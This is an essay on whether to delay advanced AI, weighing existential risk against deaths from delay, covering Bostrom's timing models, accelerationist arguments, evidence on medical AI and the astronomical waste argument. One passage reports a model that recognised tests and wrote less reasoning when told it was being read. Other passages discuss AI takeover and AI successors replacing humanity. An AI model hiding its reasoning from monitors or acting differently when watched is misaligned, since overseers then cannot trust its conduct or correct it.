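# Delaying advanced AI by a year: safety gains against lost benefits and background risks

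## What a year of delay buys and what it costs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Two related terms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a human in every area, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. People who expect such systems hope for cures for most diseases, perhaps for ageing, and for help against wars, pandemics and other disasters. Many of them also fear that the technology could act in ways its makers did not intend and cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers call such an outcome an existential catastrophe, and its probability existential risk.

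If advanced AI will save lives, each year of delay means more deaths, but a year of further safety work could be very valuable if AI may also kill everyone. Philosophers and economists have published attempts to weigh these benefits and risks since at least 2003. Their answers differ widely, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they count different things as losses.

In the simplest version of the problem, a system is ready and its developers face a single decision. They can launch it today, with a probability p0 that the launch causes an existential catastrophe, or they can work on its safety for another year and launch at a lower probability p1. Real deployment would hardly be this simple. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments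 that merge into the economy. He keeps the single date because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the same considerations to apply to messier cases.

The gain from waiting is the difference p0 − p1, which has to be weighed against three drawbacks. People whom advanced AI might have saved die during the year. Nuclear arsenals, engineered diseases and other dangers remain, and one of them could cause a catastrophe before any launch. Political conditions may also be worse by the time of the launch, with the world more militarised or closer to war.

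### State risk and transition risk

Some of these dangers grow with time and others do not. Bostrom drew this distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with originating it, though a few earlier mentions exist.

A state risk comes with being in a certain condition, and it adds up for as long as the condition lasts. For example, unless somebody deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can happen. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. The standard case is the one-off launch of a superintelligent system. The risk depends on how well people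 have prepared by the time of the launch, and it may make little difference whether the change then takes a fraction of a second or most of a day.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. In a question to Ord during an interview about the book, Andy Fitch drew the practical lesson that humanity needs to meet state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks as sustainably as possible.

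A year of delay always adds a year of state risk. It can lower the transition risk, but only if somebody uses the year well. If safety research made no progress in that time, the delay would add state risk without lowering transition risk. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a transition, and it depends on the particular case.

Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the present are so low beside the transition risk of superintelligence that a decade's delay would add very little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, reports an objection. Astronomers see no trace of other civilisations among some 10²² stars, so some step between a lifeless star system and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably something other than runaway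 AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a spacefaring civilisation. Dangers that strike before AI would then deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them. The objection depends on the guess that the hard step lies ahead, and one participant in the discussion replied that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to be that step.

Bostrom's classification of AI as a transition risk applies to a fast takeoff, in which a system passes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If powerful but unreliable systems instead run much of the economy for decades, the risk accumulates for as long as we live with them, as it does with nuclear weapons.

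### When one more year is worth it

Let V be the value of a successful launch, and let L be the yearly loss rate, the share of V that a year of waiting destroys. A launch today has an expected value of (1 − p0) × V. A launch in a year's time has an expected value of (1 − L) × (1 − p1) × V, because a fraction L of the prize has gone by then. The later launch is better when

p0 − p1 > L × (1 − p1)

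Another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces launch risk by more than the yearly loss rate multiplied by the chance of success. The rule includes the chance of success because waiting loses benefits, such as cures, only if the system would have delivered them instead of killing everyone.

Suppose that the launch risk is 20% and that a year of work removes a tenth of it. The risk falls to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. If the yearly loss is 0.76%, about the share of the world's people who die each year, the delay loses 0.76% × 0.82, or about 0.62 points, so waiting is clearly better. If the launch risk is 5%, the same rate of progress gains only 0.5 points and the delay loses 0.73, so launching is better. On these assumptions, waiting is better when the launch risk is above about 7%. With a yearly loss of 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 1%.

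The rule leaves out the year of life that people gain by waiting, which they get even if the launch later kills them. A careful calculation adds this year to the value of the later launch. It hardly matters if a successful launch would give people many centuries of life, but it does if the gain is only ten or twenty years.

Politics affects the rule mainly through p1. A year of safety work may make the system itself safer while the world becomes a more dangerous place to launch it, and p1 has to reflect both. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a magazine summary of the 2026 paper, lists several ways a pause could backfire: development could move underground, governments could militarise it or cheat on their agreements, and unused computing power could accumulate and make the eventual deployment more explosive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also lists war and a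 stockpile of hardware among the things that could raise the risk from AI. War matters beyond AI as well. Ord told Fitch that ruling out a war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, so a delay that made such a war more likely could raise L along with p1. If p1 ends up above p0, the delay has made the launch more dangerous, and waiting is the worse choice even before counting the deaths during that year.

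### What counts as a loss

With the launch risks given, the answer turns on L, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about L.

Bostrom gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. AI could not prevent all of these deaths, so 62 million is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. New treatments take years to reach patients, but if delaying AI by a year delays every treatment by a year, the world still goes through an extra year at the old death rate, only later. The deaths attributable to delay would be fewer if doctors could get the same treatments from weaker AI systems that nobody proposes to delay.

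On the person-affecting view, the interests that matter are those of people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. A successful launch could give them much longer lives, and anyone who dies during the delay loses that chance. L is then about 0.76% if AI could prevent nearly all deaths, plus a little for other catastrophes. One percentage point of launch risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the 62 million deaths in a year are equivalent to about three quarters of a point. Bostrom's 2026 model, which measures outcomes by the life expectancy of people alive today, rests on this view. *Superintelligence 27* points out that the view favours speed because people now alive are likely to die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Once they have a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other means, they too should be careful about trading safety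 for speed.

The impersonal view also counts the value of all the future lives that may or may not come to exist. The 62 million deaths are as bad as before, but other people are born, and humanity's long-run prospects are nearly the same at the end of the year as at the start. The threat to those prospects during the year is an existential catastrophe from a cause other than AI, so L shrinks to roughly the background risk h, the yearly probability of such a catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war as 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 0.001% a year. Other dangers make h higher than that, and researchers disagree about how much.

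The two views differ enough on L to reverse the verdict, even if neither is mistaken about AI. In the earlier example, the launch carries a 5% risk, which a year of work would lower by half a percentage point. The developers should launch if L is 0.76%, but wait if L is 0.001%, because the reduction in risk is then about five hundred times L.

People dispute which view to adopt, and Bostrom has worked from both. The mathematician Olle Häggström found the single-minded focus on people alive today in the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the vast numbers of people who may live in the far future helped found longtermism, which gives those people great moral weight. In a note to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for length. He also advises readers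 not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that anyone who wants the best date all things considered must include factors he left out.

### How large is the gain?

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the risk from launching a superintelligence, because no such launch has happened. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers a guess. It starts with a 50% risk from a superintelligence launched in 2022. This is lower than the 90% or more that might apply if nobody had ever worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It is higher than Ord's 10% for the whole century, which assumes serious efforts to reduce the risk. The paper then assumes that each year of research removes about one percentage point, so the problem would take around fifty years to solve. Progress might slow as researchers use up the easier problems,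 or speed up as more researchers join and the systems they study come to resemble a superintelligence. The paper assumes that these tendencies combine to make progress roughly linear.

It calls the numbers very uncertain but defends using them, arguing that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so estimates within a factor of ten are good enough to compare them. This argument holds if the only background danger is something like Ord's estimate for nuclear war, because a gain of one point, or even a tenth of a point, far exceeds a loss of 0.001%. It fails once deaths during the year of delay count. At a launch risk near 50%, a yearly loss of 0.76% is equivalent to about 0.39 points, so a gain of one point would justify the delay but a gain of a tenth of a point would not. Deciding on behalf of people now alive therefore requires a much better estimate of the gain than anyone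 has.

The value of delay depends on the pattern of research progress as well as its speed. If research lowers the launch risk by a fixed number of percentage points each year, and one year's gain exceeds its losses by a good margin, waiting can stay worthwhile until the risk is almost gone. If research instead removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year, the yearly gain shrinks along with the risk, and the losses eventually exceed it. No experiment has yet shown which pattern holds or measured g, so anyone who calculates the value of a year's delay has to assume both the pattern and the value of g.

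## The accelerationist claim that delay costs lives

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay in praise of technology and free markets. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), and he called deaths that a suppressed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His premise, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), is that medicine is still in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together.

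Andreessen's passage combines three claims that need separate arguments. The mildest is that delay does harm, because advanced AI would save people who will otherwise die. A stronger claim is that this harm outweighs any safety gained from the delay. The harshest is that imposing the delay is a wrong like killing.

People can accept that delay does harm and still favour it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also calls on companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

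Early critics doubted that Andreessen had a real opponent. A second article in Fortune (2023), published a day after the first, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* accused him of attacking a straw man. Andreessen has since gained an opponent in Amodei, who argues in his essay for slowing the most capable general models but does not object to medical software.

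Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. One of its early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from thermodynamics and the idea that life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. But according to *What is up with e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most supporters just like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better, so they see slowing AI as like banning penicillin. The post infers that they think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the expected lives saved by faster progress far exceed the expected deaths. One reader replied that many in the movement are more open about wanting AI to be humanity's successor. Anyone with that motive would want to go faster even if they expected it to kill more people than it saved.

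Matthew Barnett, a frequent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases his case in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) on the billions of people now alive who would gain from faster medical progress, more wealth and a greater variety of products. A year's delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points would still seem clearly worthwhile to him, but a decade's delay that cut it by one point would not. The choice then depends on facts about AI and medicine, which he says require investigation rather than philosophy.

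Amodei's call for a slowdown revived the argument in the press. A September 2026 column in Townhall warned that a slowdown could harm patients through missed insights, late diagnoses and tools that never reach them. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) opposes him on other grounds, mainly the freedom to build and the record of earlier warnings. One earlier warning came in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI and the company held back its language model GPT-2, which now looks primitive, for fear of fake news and spam.

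### How many deaths a year of delay costs

Suppose that medicine built on transformative AI will eventually prevent D deaths a year. It cannot do so on the day of the launch, because researchers must first find treatments and test them on patients, and manufacturers and hospitals must then deliver them. Let f(s) be the share of D that the new medicine prevents in the year that begins s years after the launch. This share starts near zero and rises to 1 once the rollout is complete. If the launch comes in year T, the deaths prevented up to some distant year H are

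D × [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(H − T)]

Delaying the launch by a year removes only the last term, f(H − T), from the sum. The rollout is complete by year H with or without the delay, so that term equals 1 and the delay results in D additional deaths.

If D is at its upper limit of 62 million deaths a year, and new treatments prevent a further tenth of these deaths each year for ten years, then a one-year delay leaves the world a year behind throughout the rollout. That means 6.2 million extra deaths a year for ten years, or 62 million in total. If the first treatment takes twenty years to arrive, the total is the same, but the extra deaths occur twenty years later.

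The lag between advanced AI and the rollout of its treatments doesn't change how many people die because of a year's delay, but it changes who they are. If the lag is long, they are people who fall ill during the later rollout, many of them healthy today. Most patients who are dying now would die with or without the delay. The argument that delay harms people with terminal illnesses therefore depends on a fast rollout as well as a capable AI.

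The calculation assumes that the rollout would take as long after a late launch as after an early one. Governments might use the extra year to speed up trials and approvals. If that shortened the rollout from ten years to eight, it would prevent as many deaths as the delay caused. An accelerationist can fairly answer that governments could make the same preparations without a delay, so the lives saved count in favour of delay only if the preparations would not otherwise happen in time.

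Counting deaths also leaves out how many years of life each person loses. A treatment that gives an 85-year-old two more years is worth far less than one that stops ageing. If AI only speeds up ordinary medical progress, each person who dies because of a year's delay loses perhaps a decade of life. They would lose centuries only if AI ended ageing, which is much less certain.

### What makes the number smaller

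Several things bring the death toll of a delay below 62 million. One is that ordinary medical research continues during the delay. By the time AI-designed treatments would have reached everyone, researchers without transformative AI would have found some equivalent treatments. D has to measure the difference in deaths with and without transformative AI, so it excludes deaths that ordinary progress would have prevented by then.

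Many people also die because they do not get treatments that already exist. Antiviral drugs cure about 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, yet about two thirds of patients do not get proper treatment, according to sources listed in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026). Accidents, violence and war kill others. New drugs alone would not prevent these deaths, though transformative AI might reduce them in other ways, such as by making drugs cheap or cars safer.

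Narrower AI tools matter most to the dispute, because a delay need not stop them. Examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that read medical scans. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that even if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could keep using the general models they have, and these could still transform medicine. One reader commenting on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that economic growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic ability stopped at its 2027 level.

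Barnett argues that society cannot get the medical benefits now and leave the dangerous systems for later. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace human workers in many kinds of job. As an example, he says that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced the MRI scanner, because the scanner depended on other industries, such as plants that liquefy helium on a large scale. He concludes that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or reverse ageing. The agents that could speed up the whole economy are also the ones people fear, and he thinks nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

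The example is evidence against the idea that a few specialised programs could replace general AI. It is weaker evidence that the loss from a year's delay is the full D, because today's general models already help with many tasks outside medicine and would continue to during a delay. How much of the later benefit they could supply in that time is unknown.

The table covers three sets of assumptions and also multiplies by the chance that the launch succeeds. Each percentage applies to the deaths that remain after the row above. All the percentages are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

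| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from all causes | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share that future medicine could prevent | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Share that ordinary progress would leave | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| Share that narrower AI would leave | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Chance that the launch succeeds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected deaths from a year's delay | 7 million | 21 million | 43 million |
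| Equivalent launch risk | 0.09 points | 0.25 points | 0.52 points |

The bottom row expresses the deaths as an equivalent launch risk, counting each percentage point as 82 million expected deaths. In the middle column, a year of delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the launch risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Even after every reduction, the low column leaves seven million deaths from delay, but not all the world's deaths can be attributed to it.

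This conversion counts all deaths equally. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, whereas a failed launch would kill children as well. If AI medicine would add only a decade or two to most lives, a failed launch would take more years from each victim, on average, than a delay would, and an even smaller reduction in launch risk would justify waiting.

### How much AI has sped up medicine

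The high estimates of D depend on a forecast. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95%, according to a summary by Emma Pierson, an AI professor he once mentored (*I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, The Atlantic, June 2026). The essay is weak evidence about the speed of medicine because Amodei was forecasting what a future system would do, and his company hopes to build that system.

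Measured results so far are much more modest, and some of the best come from screening. Demsas cites the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, in which AI detection software contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers, those that appear between screenings. This doesn't mean that deaths fell by the same proportion, but early detection can make a large difference. Nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with only about a third of those whose cancer has spread.

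AI has also begun to produce drugs that reach patients. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is usually fatal. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug targets and to design the molecule. In the trial, 71 patients took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for twelve weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and it was too small and short to show whether the drug prolongs life. A larger trial will take years, no matter how quickly AI found the molecule.

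Other evidence concerns adoption more than health. Townhall reports that by June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, and that 76% of doctors in a survey saw advantages for patient care. An authorised device may save many lives or only reduce paperwork, and the column says that most medical AI has so far handled administrative tasks. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* finds that doctors regularly use both general and specialised models, but that independent evaluations and real-world data on patient outcomes are lacking. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *F Cancer* that AI was supposed to change the toll of cancer and so far has not.

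Because results to date are weak, accelerationists have no measured rate of lives saved to extrapolate from. Their forecast could still be right, since it concerns far stronger systems.

Pierson gives reasons to expect slow progress even from those stronger systems. AI does best in fields such as chess, where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened. Much of mathematics and coding is similar. Data on cancer come from biological experiments and clinical trials, which take time, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. The data also give only an imperfect picture of how cells become cancerous. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. The journalist Kelsey Piper made a similar argument in her debate with Demsas. She said that language models are good at tasks whose results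 people can verify, but that the search for a cancer cure involves many tasks without verifiable results. Demsas was cautiously optimistic, because much of diagnosis and treatment is pattern matching, at which AI excels.

Pierson's reasons affect the count in two ways. Slow trials lengthen the rollout, which postpones the loss without changing D. Scarce and misleading data may keep AI from ever finding some of the cures, which would make D smaller. A defender of the forecast can answer both points by arguing that hundreds of millions of AI researchers could design better experiments, recruit patients faster and organise factories, and might in time find ways to check a drug's safety without long human trials. These are reasonable hopes about an untested system, and no trial to date can confirm them or rule them out.

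She also thinks that medicine already has plenty of intelligence it isn't using. AlphaFold predicts protein structures very accurately but has not revolutionised drug development, and other programs match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. If the shortage is of data, trials and adoption, a more capable model will not end it quickly, and delaying that model will lead to fewer deaths than if the shortage were of intelligence.

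The boundary between medical AI and dangerous AI is also uncertain. The Townhall column complains that politicians lump hospital software together with the frontier models that raise alarms about cyberattacks and engineered diseases. That distinction supports slowing only frontier models at least as well as it supports no slowdown. But the column also mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model being used for antibiotic discovery, and Spichak describes a contested study in which general models beat OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, on benchmarks. If general models are better at medicine and biology, Barnett is right that slowing them slows medicine too.

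### Whether the deaths outweigh the safety gained

Barnett chose two examples that are far from the break-even point. In the first, a one-year delay lowers launch risk by ten percentage points, which prevents 820 million expected deaths, while at most 62 million people die because of the delay. In the second, a ten-year delay lowers the risk by one point, which prevents 82 million expected deaths. Barnett counts nearly a billion deaths from that delay. The present death rate gives about 620 million, which is still far more than 82 million. To break even, each year of delay must lower launch risk by about three quarters of a point if AI could save everyone, or by a quarter of a point on the middle assumptions above. People who disagree about a one-year delay mostly disagree about whether it would lower the risk by more or less than that.

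Barnett thinks delay would bring almost no safety benefit, because the probability that AI directly causes extinction is very low and delay would barely reduce it. He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, and that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and at keeping within their safety guidelines. He finds no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence.

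His history of technology is persuasive for failures that leave people alive to learn from them. An air crash kills a few hundred passengers, and investigators then study the wreckage. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. Slower development at the frontier would also leave existing models in service, so companies would keep gaining experience with them during the delay. Whether that experience carries over to much stronger systems is an open question. If it does not, both sides have a problem, because a year spent studying weaker models adds little safety and years of good behaviour by those models are no reassurance about stronger ones.

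Evidence from later in 2026 weakens Barnett's argument from good behaviour. Rodriguez recounts that testers of OpenAI's model Astra found it could recognise about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Good conduct in a test is therefore a poorer guide to conduct elsewhere than Barnett assumed in January, although this does not prove that Astra was deceiving anyone.

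Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of several cancers. At 35 she has already had her ovaries removed, and carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40. She would gain more than most people from an early cure, yet she favors delay, and wrote in The Atlantic that she was hoping GPT-6 would be a disappointment. She doubts a cure is close, and she thinks AI's other effects are arriving too quickly for institutions to manage.

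Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared that someone might use it to develop biological weapons, so at first it prevented the model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. A model that its makers cannot release safely may do little for patients, so some safety work brings medical benefits forward instead of delaying them.

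One patient's preference cannot settle the matter for others. Pierson could reasonably hope to benefit from better screening and ordinary research over several decades, while an 80-year-old with heart failure has no such prospect and might gladly take a risk that Pierson would refuse. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who lost his mother to cancer, describes the power of this appeal in the Center's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*. Accelerationists speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because progress came too late. If AI can really cure cancer, which kills almost 10 million people a year, then anyone who slows it down for safety seems to be letting patients die. Harris responds by questioning whether AI can cure cancer.

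The benefits of AI can also lead someone to accept a slowdown but reject a pause. Amodei called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable in his second essay on pacing, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argued partly that "there are great benefits to AI", but he also feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and believed that companies could build it safely.

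### Whether delay is a form of killing

Andreessen's word "murder" implies more than that delay causes deaths. Murder normally involves an intention to kill, and a government that postpones a launch for safety intends to keep people alive. But an accelerationist can drop the word and still hold that the government gravely wrongs patients who die because of the delay.

A legal ban on AI development looks more like using force to stop others from helping than like choosing not to help, so its supporters cannot excuse it by saying that disease causes the deaths. If someone holds a gun to a surgeon's head and prevents an operation, and the patient dies, most people would say that the gunman harmed the patient. But a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure has harmed nobody, even though the same number of patients may die.

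But the surgeon's operation endangers only a patient who has agreed to it. If it also had a one in twenty chance of filling the hospital with poisonous gas, stopping it might be right even though the patient would die, depending on how many people were in the building. A launch with a 5% risk of killing everyone has an expected toll of 410 million deaths, and almost none of the people at risk had a say in the decision. If using force counts as killing when people die as a result, it is hard to see why imposing that risk does not.

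Drug regulation raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Regulators make patients wait for a new drug while trials test whether it is safe and effective, and some die before it reaches the market. Few people call this murder, but many accuse regulators of being too slow, which is a complaint about how they weigh deaths from waiting against deaths from bad drugs.

Barnett also puts the burden of proof on those who want delay because caution across a whole society usually requires regulation and coercion. He prefers a presumption of liberty, since the freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty and lengthened their lives. He doubts that anyone would now wish Britain had industrialised far more cautiously. The presumption is much weaker when innovators endanger everyone else's lives than when they risk mainly their own money and safety. He and his critics disagree on the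 factual question of whether advanced AI endangers everyone else's lives.

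## Bostrom's astronomical waste argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that safety matters more than speed, even though people who could one day live around other stars will never exist if humanity gets there late. That loss is trillions of times larger than the one accelerationists count, which is the patients who die during a delay. The paper is about advanced technology in general, but its argument became a standard reason for delaying AI.

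### Potential lives lost per second

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every year before humanity settles space wastes resources that could have supported people. Bostrom estimates the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. He takes the supercluster to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10²³ potential lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives per second.

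This is his cautious figure. He reaches a higher one by assuming that computers could run simulated minds with experiences like ours. By one estimate, machinery built around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which comes to roughly 10²⁹ lives lost per second. Nobody has built anything like this technology, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the numbers being very large. It would still hold if the lower figure were a thousand times too high.

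On the lower figure, a year's delay loses about 10²¹ potential lives, or about sixteen trillion for each person who dies in an ordinary year. Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, and most count possible people as fully as actual ones. To them, bringing settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity. People who care more about friendship, character or art than about pleasure can reach the same view if they accept that a good life is worth no less because many others exist, and that value counts the same whenever it occurs.

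### Why the conclusion reverses

An existential catastrophe could destroy humanity or permanently limit what it can do, so that it never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the time that a catastrophe would.

Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He does not show the working, but it follows from the same rule that decides whether one more year is worth it. Suppose that the resources will last another T years and would support a constant population once people have settled space. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of a successful future. If it lowers the risk from p0 to p1, it is worthwhile when

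d < T × (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1)

If T is one billion years and the risk falls by one percentage point, the numerator is 10 million years. Dividing by the chance of success gives a somewhat longer limit, about 12 million years if the risk falls from 20% to 19%. If the resources last several billion years, the limit is several times longer. The yearly loss rate L is 1/T, or at most about one billionth.

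Delay also reduces the resources we could ever use, because the expansion of the universe carries some galaxies permanently out of reach each year. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a delay of 50 million years would lose about as much expected value as one percentage point of existential risk.

Bostrom therefore reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Eleven years later, in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called a version of this maxim a rule of thumb that would sometimes give the wrong answer.

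Even mild discounting of future value greatly changes the exchange rate between delay and risk, though Bostrom says the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. If value counts for 1% less for each year it arrives late, a one-year delay loses 1% of future value, so avoiding a percentage point of risk justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they think a person's happiness matters equally whenever she lives.

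The rate also depends on the assumption that a civilisation that survives the arrival of advanced technology will be safe for a very long time. If humanity faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of being destroyed every year, with or without that technology, it could expect to last about ten thousand more years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then justify only about a century of delay. Bostrom expects a civilisation spread across many galaxies to be very hard to destroy, but nobody can check this. Even at the lower rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point.

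### What changes for people alive today

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who hold the person-affecting view. They leave most future people out of their calculation, because almost any large decision affects which sperm fertilises which egg. Different people would be born with a delay than without one, so the delay makes none of them better or worse off.

If nobody now alive will live to see space settlement, extinction would cut each living person's life short by perhaps 40 years. Bostrom, writing when there were about six billion people, considered this loss comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it would not override everything else.

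Bostrom, however, thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people would benefit from space settlement below about 1%, because medicine might halt ageing or technology might advance very suddenly. Even a small chance of living for perhaps billions of years could dominate the calculation, unless extra life becomes less valuable as it accumulates. He was unsure whether it would. More money adds little to the well-being of someone as rich as Bill Gates, but longer life and greater mental powers might continue to add to it.

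On these assumptions, extinction is far worse for people alive today, but so is dying of old age just before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers and should put more emphasis on speed, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety. Bostrom modeled this balance for AI in 2026.

### Whether AI successors would preserve the value

The argument depends on existential catastrophe destroying nearly all future value. An asteroid that killed all complex life would do this, but Barnett objects that an AI takeover would not, because the AIs that killed or displaced humanity could build a civilisation across the galaxies. If those AIs were conscious or had preferences that mattered morally, a utilitarian would have to count their lives too.

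Barnett agrees that human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. But he objects that longtermists who argue for delaying AI usually treat the end of the human species as the end of all value. They rarely argue that AI successors would create less value than humans, so he suspects them of an unstated preference for their own species. Without that preference, he thinks, an AI takeover looks more like one generation replacing another. He therefore rests his case for speed on the interests of people alive today.

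How much Barnett's objection weakens Bostrom's argument depends on v, the expected value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Preventing a takeover saves only 1 − v of what is at stake. If v is one half, preventing a percentage point of takeover risk is worth 5 million years of delay instead of 10 million. Even if v is 0.99, it is worth 100,000 years. The objection therefore succeeds only if AI successors would, on average, do about as well as humanity or better. It also doesn't cover catastrophes that leave no successors, such as an engineered disease that kills everyone before AI systems can maintain themselves.

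In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in the discussion below it, he gave reasons for thinking that v could be this high. Octopuses seem to be conscious even though their brains share almost no structures with ours, so consciousness may arise readily in intelligent beings. AIs also learn from human writing and would probably pick up human moral concepts. And since few humans are utilitarians, AIs could easily be more utilitarian than we are.

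In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an AI safety researcher replied that nearly all the value will come from agents who deliberately try to create it. Two such agents may disagree about which experiences are best, so one might produce a hundred times less value by the other's standards from the same computing power. The researcher expects thoughtful humans to agree with each other more than with an AI that seized power. Even if only a tenth of people cared about creating this value, they might cheaply buy most of the computing power from those who preferred land or status. Barnett answered that an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much well-being as an AI that an altruist makes happy.

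Another alignment researcher offered a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. Utilitarianism then gets a weight of 1/1,000 if human values shape the future, but an expected weight of 1/1,000,000 if an AI's values are picked at random from the full million. Barnett responded that human values also change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The researcher thought that future humans would still share much more with us than an AI would, and that pleasure, pain and empathy help explain why some humans become utilitarians. The model assumes that concern for everyone's well-being is rare among possible minds, but that is the point in dispute, and nobody has good evidence either way. If most intelligent beings come to have this concern, much less would be lost in an AI takeover.

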